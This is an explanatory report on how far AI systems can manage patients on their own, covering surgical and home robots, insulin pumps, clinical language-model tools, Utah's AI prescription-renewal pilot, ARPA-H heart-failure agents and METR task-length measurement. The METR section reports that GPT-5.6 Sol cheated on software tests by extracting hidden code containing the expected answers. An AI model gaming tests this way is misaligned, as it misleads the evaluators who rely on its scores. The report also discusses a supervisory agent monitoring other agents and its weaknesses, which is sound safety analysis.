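Most surgical robots move only when a surgeon moves the controls. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a review of 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. The review graded them from Level 0 (no autonomy) to Level 5 (full autonomy). It placed 86% at Level 1, where the robot assists the surgeon, and none at Level 4 or 5. One of the few at Level 2, AquaBeam, treats benign enlargement of the prostate. It removes tissue by itself with a jet of water, following a plan that the surgeon has set.

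Research systems have gone further. In *SRT-H*, by Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), a robot carried out part of a gallbladder removal on organs from pigs. It gripped the gallbladder, found the duct and the artery, clipped them and cut them with scissors. According to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, this sequence involves 17 tasks, and the robot was slower than a surgeon. The robot completed every task without human help on all eight gallbladders, none of which it had trained on.

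The software has two levels. The upper model takes camera images and produces instructions in words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and the lower model turns each instruction into movement. According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), the team collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, they deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as the one after a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover. This training helped in one run, when the clip applier approached both tubes at once and the upper model redirected it to one. This is also a closed loop, but a correction takes seconds instead of weeks.

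A perfect score on eight organs leaves a lot of doubt about how reliable the robot is. A robot that succeeds only 69% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of eight successes in a row (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The organs were also dead, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The robot did only the clipping and cutting, while a surgeon also has to expose the duct beforehand and free the gallbladder from the liver afterwards.

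Live animals are harder to operate on. An earlier robot, STAR, stitched bowel in four live pigs, and *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that its stitches were more evenly spaced than those of expert surgeons. STAR relied on markers and on planning software that engineers had written for the task. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, instead trained a robot on recordings of surgeons removing the appendix from four live rabbits, then tested it on four others. It completed the operation in three, but in the fourth a safety limit stopped one arm at the handover and the surgeon finished by hand. All four test rabbits survived the week of follow-up.

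The surgeon did more here than in the gallbladder experiment, placing the instruments and pressing a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation came next. The surgeon could also take back control at any time. The robot controlled the instruments for between 15 and 34 seconds per animal, during which it grasped and lifted the appendix and burned through it with an electric current. It moved quite well, but the surgeon had to press the key because the software meant to recognise the phase agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time.

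### Robots in homes and hospitals

No robot has looked after a patient for months. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026), a survey of robots run by general AI models, found no benchmark in which a robot holds a role for even several days. It reports that hospital robots already ride lifts and carry supplies between fixed points, but that robotic care of older people has not got beyond trials.

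Household chores are the tasks closest to hands-on care that have published success rates. Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed them in *Where Autonomy Works*, for the research institute Epoch AI. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a success rate of 99.4% and no human intervention. Physical Intelligence's robots folded t-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time, but jeans and other harder items only 75%. No robot had cleaned a whole kitchen or cooked a pasta dish. The most care-like task in the review was carrying a person through a building, as self-driving wheelchairs do when they take passengers between floors at Narita Airport.

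Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, has attempted longer sequences of actions. Its Helix 02 system unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions and no human help (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). In other demonstrations, the robot took a single pill out of a box and dispensed 5 millilitres from a syringe, according to The Decoder. Both abilities might help someone with stiff hands, although Figure AI calls the results early. In the company's own later test, its robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes they had not seen before. This figure is more informative than most because any attempt that needed a safety intervention counted as a failure.

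Other home robots rely on human help. 1X sells its NEO robot with remote supervision by a company expert for chores the robot can't yet do alone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks.

The most negative result comes from *PAIR* (2026), which tested household robots in homes with connected appliances. Six versions of learned robot controllers attempted 120 long episodes and completed none, although a human operator had done every task during training. The robots still failed when given a correct plan. In *BABA-Bench*, by contrast, two models passed nearly all their runs once they had a verified route. Arranging a walker by phone and email is mostly a planning problem, whereas these robots failed at opening the door and picking up the object. They improved most where a planner could operate appliances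 directly through software, and success at those steps rose from 0.4% to about 14%. Connected medical devices in the home might therefore help an AI agent more than robot arms would.

Even so, planning household work is far from solved. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested planning on long chores given as free-form instructions, and the top models fully completed only 16% of the tasks. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026), the best planner completed 45.3% of the simulated tasks.

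### Why physical skill lags

One common explanation is a shortage of data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but hardly anyone records what a nurse's hands do when she turns a patient in bed. Yee and colleagues point out that when a surgeon operates with hand-held instruments, the video is kept but the movements are not recorded. They had to build sensors for the instruments before they could collect that data.

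Small errors matter more when a robot has to touch something. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. In a simulator, an early version of Yee and colleagues' system lifted the appendix in 81% of attempts, but in only 19% when they left the depth sensor about a third of a second out of sync with the other sensors. Cleaning skin also requires the right amount of force, since a carer has to press hard enough to clean it without tearing it, and an old person's skin tears easily.

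Some errors are rare but very costly. Surgeons cut or clip the wrong duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, and the patient may need major surgery to repair it. If a robot performed *n* operations without this injury, the highest injury rate still compatible with the result (at the usual 95% level) would be about:

3 / *n*

Eight operations without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the robot's failure rate is below 31%. Showing that it is no worse than surgeons would take about 1,000 such operations, each on a different patient, whereas a chatbot can go through 1,000 written cases in an afternoon.

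Patients also differ from the practice material. When Yee and colleagues tried an early version of their system on a dead rabbit, the phase-recognition software typically jumped to the last phase within about ten seconds, because the camera images didn't look like the ones it had trained on. Homes vary as well. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation of robots and connected devices helping residents, an agent passed 11 tasks in the main house but failed 9 of them in at least one other house. In seven of eight homes, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

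Patients also keep moving while an AI system thinks, but many simulations pause. In one navigation test that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes, eight models finished difficult routes safely in 19.8% of attempts when the simulation paused and in 0.7% when it kept running. If a model needs ten seconds to decide what to do, a man who loses his balance on the way to the bathroom will fall before it responds.

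Researchers disagree about which of these obstacles matters most. Generalist, a robotics company, argues that more training data and computing power steadily improve physical skill. It says its GEN-1 model reaches "production-level success rates" on a broad range of tasks (Ars Technica, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, 2026), though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. Grid Robotics puts more weight on general reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no special training for the tasks, scored 22.5% on RoboDojo, a simulated manipulation benchmark, higher than all 40 trained controllers publicly available at the time. A previous-generation model scored 0.9% with the same controls. Astra had a written recipe for the tasks, so the comparison with the controllers is not quite even.

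Both arguments have merit, but the reasoning argument seems weakest for the physical skills that care requires. On RobotWorld, a broader benchmark, Astra completed 19.0% of the tasks and none of the 11 that involved moving around on legs or wheels. Grid Robotics itself lists precise handling and contact among the main remaining weaknesses. The rabbit experiment also complicates the data argument, because correcting the timing of the sensors more than quadrupled the success rate without extra demonstrations. Some of what looks like a shortage of data may therefore be poor measurement.

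### Directing other people's hands

Suppose an AI agent sets the doses for the woman with heart failure, a nurse draws her blood, and she weighs herself each morning. The agent may be managing her or only advising the people who do, depending on how much of management is physical work.

An AI that leaves the physical work to others can arguably still manage patients, because doctors already work this way. A cardiologist seldom draws blood or hands out tablets, and the 2018 commentary by Cook and colleagues lists teamwork among the features of management. A trial in Los Angeles shows that the person in charge may need to do little by hand. Victor, Lynch and colleagues (2018) sent pharmacists to barbershops to treat Black men with high blood pressure, under an agreement with the men's doctors. After six months, systolic pressure had fallen by 27 millimetres of mercury, compared with 9 where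 barbers only encouraged the men to see a doctor and change their habits. The physical work was limited to measuring blood pressure with a cuff and doing an occasional blood test. Most of the skill lay in choosing drugs, raising doses and returning to see the men. The men's trust in their barbers probably helped too, and patients might not extend that trust to an AI agent.

The people who carry out an AI agent's instructions also make decisions. A nurse who comes to draw blood may notice that the patient is breathless, or refuse an order that looks wrong. If the patient does well, the nurse deserves some of the credit, and a test that gives it all to the agent overstates what the agent can do. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* raises the same problem with commercial robots, whose remote operators often decide what to do next, check the result and recover from mistakes. It recommends that companies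 report the number of human interventions.

One way to separate the two cases is to imagine a helper who follows every instruction competently but adds nothing of their own. If the patient would do about as well with this helper, the agent is managing her. A patient with high blood pressure probably would, because using a blood pressure cuff takes little judgement and the decisions can wait a day for the agent.

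Stroke recovery is different because a physiotherapist has to decide from one moment to the next how much to help. When she walks with a patient, she feels his knee start to give and supports him before he falls. If she had to describe the problem to an agent first, the answer would come too late. A simple instruction, such as to get patients moving sooner and more often, couldn't replace her judgement either. AVERT, an international trial of 2,104 stroke patients published in 2015, found that getting patients out of bed earlier and more often than usual made outcomes slightly worse. Three months later, 46% of the early group had little or no disability, compared with 50% of those who got up at the usual pace.

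Training relatives hasn't solved the problem either. In ATTEND, a trial of 1,250 stroke patients in India published in 2017, hospital staff taught family members to carry out rehabilitation at home. After six months, 47% of patients had died or depended on others for daily life, with or without the training. The trial had no group with regular professional therapy at home, so it doesn't show whether therapists would have done better. But it counts against the idea that good instructions to a willing relative are enough.

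| Condition | Physical work over the months | How much an AI agent could manage by directing others |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | Cuff readings, tablets, a few blood tests | Nearly all |
| Type 2 diabetes | Glucose readings, tablets or injections, eye and foot checks | Most |
| Heart failure | Daily weight, frequent blood tests, examination for fluid | Most, while the patient is stable |
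| Low-risk prostate cancer under surveillance | PSA tests, scans, biopsies | Most, unless he needs surgery |
| Gallstones that need surgery | One operation and care of the wound | Preparation and follow-up only |
| Recovery from a severe stroke | Help with moving and washing every day, hands-on therapy | Drugs, appointments and the weekly plan |

These placements are judgements, and the answer in a patient's row may not fit him. A man with high blood pressure and dementia may need someone to put the cuff on him and watch him swallow his tablets, while a man recovering from a mild stroke might do his exercises alone from a video. A single patient may also need both kinds of care. Most people who have had a stroke take blood pressure tablets to prevent another, and an agent could adjust the tablets from home readings while a physiotherapist works on the patient's walking.

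## Software that has adjusted treatment for real patients

Insulin pumps that set their own doses, on sale since 2017, are the clearest case of software adjusting treatment for months without a clinician approving each change. Companies and hospitals have also begun to use language models with patients, for a much wider range of illnesses, but have given the models far less control over treatment.

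### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar from the blood into cells. Too little insulin slowly damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, while too much can lower blood sugar within an hour or two until the patient is confused or unconscious.

An automated system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump with a thin tube into the body, and a control program that connects them. It repeats the same loop all day:

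1. The sensor sends a glucose reading, typically every five minutes.
2. The program uses the latest readings to predict where glucose is heading.
3. It calculates how much insulin would bring the predicted level down to the target.
4. It subtracts insulin that it has already given but that hasn't acted yet.
5. The pump delivers the remainder, and the next reading starts the loop again.

In simplified form, leaving out the steady background supply, the dose is:

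dose = (*G* − *T*) / *F* − *A*

Here *G* is the predicted glucose, *T* the target, *F* the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose, and *A* the insulin already given that has not yet acted. If the program predicts 220 milligrams per decilitre, the target is 120, one unit lowers glucose by 50, and 1.2 units have not yet acted, the pump gives 0.8 units.

The subtraction matters because injected insulin takes about an hour to reach its full effect. If the patient needs 2 units and the program doesn't subtract *A*, her glucose will have hardly moved five minutes after the first dose, so the program will give nearly 2 units again. Within half an hour she will have had almost 12 units. A doctor who stops spironolactone because potassium is still high the next morning makes a similar mistake over a longer period.

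The Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022) tested one such system for 13 weeks in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*. The device starts with only the patient's body weight and learns the rest from how her glucose responds. She tells it when she is eating and whether the meal is smaller than usual, usual, or larger. She can adjust the glucose target or take the pump off, but neither she nor her doctor can change a dose.

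The researchers randomly assigned 219 people aged six or over to the bionic pancreas and 107 to their usual insulin with a glucose sensor. Long-term blood sugar fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% without it. Patients using the device spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the recommended glucose range. Severe low blood sugar occurred 17.7 times per 100 patients a year with the device and 10.8 times without it. These rates are based on roughly ten episodes with the device and three without, so the difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

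The device took a reading and chose a dose every five minutes, or about 26,000 times for each patient in 13 weeks. The woman with heart failure sees her doctor for a dose change only six times in about the same period, so the device gets far more chances to correct its dosing.

Other trials have extended the result. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) followed 168 people with type 1 diabetes for six months. Those with an automated pump increased their time in the target range from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) studied 319 people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin but respond to it poorly. Over 13 weeks, long-term blood sugar fell by 0.9 percentage points with an automated pump and by 0.3 without. In a small trial by Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023), 26 adults with type 2 diabetes used a system that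 needed no information about meals. They spent 66% of the time in range, compared with 32% on their ordinary treatment.

The pumps still leave much of a patient's care to people. In the bionic pancreas trial, the most common adverse event was high blood sugar after the tube into the body failed, and someone had to notice the failure and replace the tube. People also have to check the patient's feet for ulcers and decide whether she should be on insulin at all.

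### Insulin doses by voice

Many people with type 2 diabetes inject long-acting insulin once a day, and their doctors often take months to find the right dose. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) gave 16 such patients a smart speaker with a voice assistant and compared them with 16 who had usual care. Each day the assistant asked for the patient's morning glucose and last insulin dose, then told the patient how much to inject.

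Patients with the assistant reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days. The median in the other group was more than 56 days, as most of those patients had not reached their optimal dose when the eight-week trial ended. Blood sugar was under control in 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant and in 4 of the 16 without it.

The assistant set every insulin dose by fixed rules, following a protocol the patient's clinician had chosen in advance. A typical protocol of this kind adds two units every three days while morning glucose stays above 130, and cuts the dose if glucose falls below 70. The AI in this trial understood speech and kept the conversation going, but it did not make dosing decisions.

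With 32 patients, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and eight weeks is too short to show whether people keep talking to a speaker every morning. Patients with the assistant also took their insulin as prescribed 83% of the time, compared with 50% in the other group, so some of the benefit probably came from the daily reminder. As in the STRONG-HF trial, the groups differed mainly in how often patients were checked on.

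### Language models in clinics

Language models can deal with many more illnesses than a pump can, but with real patients they have mostly been used to give advice. The largest study comes from OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while a clinician types up a visit. It shows green if the notes look fine, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to look at a red warning but can overrule it. The tool takes no measurements and can't change a prescription.

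The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. When Penda later contacted the patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the physicians graded records, some of the improvement may reflect better note-taking rather than better care. OpenAI helped run the study, which tested its own model.

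Clinicians did not always act on the advice. Early on, those with the tool finished more than a third of their visits with a red warning still showing. That share fell to about a fifth only after Penda's managers coached them.

Google's AMIE, which did well with actors, has also been tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (Peter Brodeur and colleagues, 2026), a hundred adults with urgent-care appointments at an academic medical centre chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took their history and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with the doctor. A human supervisor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one.

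Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's chart, and AMIE's list had included it in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know whose plan they were reading rated AMIE's management plans about as appropriate and safe as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. When the patients were actors, AMIE had done better than the doctors. The doctors in the clinic had the advantage of seeing the patient in person and knowing what their clinic could arrange.

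Neither study shows a language model managing a patient over time. AI Consult commented on one visit at a time, and AMIE had a single conversation with each patient. Researchers used the eight-week follow-up to check whether the diagnosis had been right, and AMIE did nothing for the patient during that period.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions. A patient goes to the website of the company Doctronic, proves her identity and names the drug. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about her medical history, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes her to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*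 reports that 191 drugs are eligible, including psychiatric drugs and birth control but no injections.

Doctronic's system can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It therefore has less control over treatment than the voice assistant, which changed doses. But a renewal is often the only time during a long illness when anyone checks whether the treatment is still right.

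Utah published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who considered this appropriate 69% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all requests:

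| System's decision | Reviewing physician's view | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66% |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 6% |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 19% |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 9% |

The 6% matter most for safety because, without a physician's review, those patients would have received their drugs before anyone had checked, for example, a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases. That figure overstates the system's performance, since getting a second opinion only on disagreements can raise the approval rate but not lower it. Second physicians would probably have objected to some of the approved renewals if they had reviewed those too. Slides from the State of Utah give a fairer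 comparison, reporting that the reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose the woman with heart failure asks for more spironolactone a week after her potassium reached 5.7. If she doesn't mention the test and the system can't see her record, the AI and the reviewer may both approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records, and the state's slides list better access among later improvements. The state has also begun an independent review of the data.

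We know little about what happened to the patients. About three months in, the Office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Healthesystems reports that the first phase covers 250 patients. Even if all 250 complete it without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (3 / 250). Some harm may also go unreported, because a patient harmed by a drug she should have stopped may not connect the harm with the website.

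### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to recommend suspending the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses, and check for side effects and new drug interactions. Without this, they said, patients who keep renewing may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

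The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand, and that in the first phase a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If that phase proves safe, physicians will review renewals soon after the system issues them, and in a third phase they will check only a random sample. Healthesystems describes the second phase as a review of every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10%.

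The reply addresses the complaint about safety today but not the one about the later phases, which was the board's main worry. The board's argument about inferior treatment is also stronger than it looks from the agreement figures. Most Americans with heart failure take less than the target doses of their drugs. A system that can only renew prescriptions would keep them at those doses, and a reviewer asked whether to renew would have no reason to disagree. But busy doctors' offices also approve many refills without seeing the patient, and a patient who can't get through to the office may go without her tablets. The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show which of these effects is larger.

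The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board's call for a suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The state has since set up a working group with the board. Doctronic told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but physicians were still approving every refill in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

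Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah announced on 5 October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, much like Doctronic. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health goes further than Doctronic because its app can analyse photographs of a patient's face and issue a first prescription for acne, though only for drugs applied to the skin.

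Under Nolla's agreement, two physicians will check every prescription at first. They can stop checking every prescription only if the app agrees with the reviewing physician in at least 95% of cases and never misses a patient who should not have the drug. Doctronic's 91% would not meet that standard, although the two companies may measure agreement differently.

### Legal limits

Doctronic needed an agreement with the state because American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah can waive some state rules for companies testing AI, and the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) does so for 12 months. Either side can end it at any time. Doctronic must report monthly on its renewals, its refusals and how often physicians agreed, and patients keep the right to sue if the system harms them. According to TechTarget, Michelle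 Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about what Doctronic would owe an injured patient. She also warns of scope creep, in which a company makes large changes to a tool after a regulator or clinic has accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again.

A state can't waive federal law, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its authority over medical devices, and federal rules on prescriptions and controlled drugs still apply, according to Holland & Knight. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Some experts think the company should have asked, since the FDA oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill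 prescriptions?* (2026).

Insulin pumps went through federal review, in which a company tests one version of a device for one purpose and the FDA decides whether to allow it. This process suits a pump, which has a narrow purpose and a known algorithm, but is harder to apply to a language model that can discuss any illness and that its maker may replace within months. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, would prefer to license such systems somewhat like states license doctors, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills that take a similar approach.

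### Agents for heart failure

ADVOCATE, a programme at the US government's agency for high-risk health research, ARPA-H, aims to give AI agents authority over drug doses. ARPA-H named the teams on 9 September 2026 and has budgeted $62.7 million over four years. According to its *ADVOCATE* page, the agents should be able to change a patient's appointments, drugs, diet and exercise autonomously, and call in the human care team when necessary. The first patients will have heart failure, so the agents will have to follow something like the twelve-week titration schedule and handle its exceptions.

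| Team | Job |
|---|---|
| Atman Health | An agent that talks with patients and leaves treatment decisions to a rules engine |
| Tempus AI | An agent that extends its patient app, Olivia, with continuous monitoring |
| Updoc | A conversational agent whose every proposed action must pass rules that clinicians wrote |
| Stanford University | A supervisory agent that watches the other agents |
| Duke University | Tests across five health systems and rural sites |
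| Kaiser Permanente | Deployment across 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics |

TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* reports that the three companies must submit their agents to the FDA within 24 months, by about September 2028. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results, an independent check that Doctronic's early figures did not have.

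Stanford's supervisory agent will first filter out unusual recommendations, then check them against rules, and finally have a research agent audit them and give reasons. Its main difficulty may be false alarms. Suppose one dose change in 500 is unsafe, and the supervisor catches 90% of those but flags 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 dose changes, it would catch 18 of the 20 unsafe ones and raise 499 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 29 would be real. A clinician who has to look into every alarm might soon stop reading them carefully. A supervisor that relies on the same conversation as the first agent will also miss whatever the patient left out.

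Atman Health (2026) has given the most detail about its design. A language model reads the records and talks with patients by phone and chat. A separate program makes the treatment decisions from more than 9,000 explicit criteria and 6,900 titration profiles. It records the reasons for each recommendation and always makes the same recommendation from the same facts. Rahul Deo, a co-founder, argues that one wrong adjustment can send a heart-failure patient to the emergency department, so physicians must be able to see what the system checked and why before they let it act alone.

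This design makes errors easier to find, and it should avoid the kind of irrelevant reasoning that a referee found in AMIE's notes. But Atman's cardiologists would have to foresee conflicts like the one between the spironolactone and ramipril rules at a potassium of 5.7, and write a further rule for each. The rules also depend on the information the language model passes to them. If a patient wrongly says that she is taking her tablets and the model records this as true, the rules engine will consistently reach the wrong dose.

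Atman plans to begin with a study in shadow mode, in which the system makes recommendations but nobody acts on them. This can reveal obvious mistakes before they hurt anyone. But as with old records, when the system disagrees with the doctor, nobody sees what its choice would have led to. Atman expects to apply to the FDA at month 12 for permission to test the system as an experimental device. On that timetable, the system is unlikely to change any patient's dose on its own before late 2027. In a November statement, Atman Health (2026) kept the 24-month target and named Robert Califf, who twice led the FDA, as an adviser.

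### What the successes share

The pumps and the voice assistant had an easier task because they adjusted doses to reach a target for just one number, blood glucose. They also soon received data on the effect of each dose, so they could make up for a mistake with the next one.

| System | What it goes by | Next check on the result | Undoing a wrong decision | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
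| Insulin pump | Glucose | 5 minutes | Pause the insulin, eat sugar | Software |
| Voice assistant | Morning glucose | 1 day | Change the next dose | Software, within the clinician's rules |
| Doctronic | The patient's answers and prescription history | 30 to 90 days | Stop the drug, perhaps after harm | Physician, for now |
| A heart-failure agent | Blood pressure, pulse, potassium, kidney function, symptoms | 1 to 2 weeks | Lower the dose, though high potassium may need hospital treatment | Software for some changes, if the FDA agrees |

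An insulin dose is only partly reversible. Nobody can take the insulin back out of a patient, and a bad enough overdose can kill her before she eats anything, but the effect wears off within hours and sugar works in minutes. The pattern may also have as much to do with how researchers work as with what software can do. They can run a glucose trial in 13 weeks with a few hundred people, so they would have found success with glucose first in any case. High blood pressure would be a good test of the pattern, because it has one main number that patients can measure at home, and doctors can usually reverse a change of tablets, but the feedback takes weeks.

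No published study has shown a general AI system managing patients alone for months. The software that did run alone for months could adjust only insulin. Language models can discuss almost any illness, but they have worked for one visit at a time or with a physician approving each decision. Kaiser Permanente plans randomised trials of the heart-failure agents in ordinary care. If the agents actually set the doses, these trials could provide the first direct evidence of whether AI can manage patients alone for months, although the results for two of the three agents would partly reflect rules that cardiologists wrote.

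## Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The standard measure of how long a task AI systems can handle comes from the field of software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The best models now have horizons of many hours, perhaps a working week. Three months of heart-failure treatment may take a doctor only two hours of work, so it looks easy by this measure, which doesn't count the weeks between visits.

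### How METR finds a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do a set of software and research tasks, and METR times them.
2. An AI agent attempts each task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
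4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, as the blog emptysqua.re explains, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is.

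If *t* is the human time and *T*₅₀ the 50% horizon, the chance of success is:

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*₅₀)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *S* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *T*₅₀ × 0.25^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, was close to that ratio, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

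An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The agent itself may finish such a task in one hour or fail within minutes.

### The readings so far

The table combines METR's estimates, as reported in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), with newer ones from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

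| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

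Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal, citing The Information, reports a recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

Estimates for long tasks are much less certain than those for short ones. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. In June, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 16 hours or more, so METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. The human times for long tasks are also mostly estimates. When METR introduced the suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

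GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. For instance, METR (2026) reported in June that the model had extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

On 20 November METR published results on a new suite of much longer tasks. The week-long horizon for Astra comes from press accounts of that update, so it deserves some caution. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

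### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks are harder partly because there are more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. The agent then succeeds in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of attempts. Its chance of success drops below half once a task has 69 steps.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail in much this way on METR's tasks. In his model, the hazard, meaning the chance of failing in the next minute of human work given that nothing has gone wrong so far, is constant throughout the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

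*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t* / *T*₅₀)

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent is highly reliable only on much shorter tasks.

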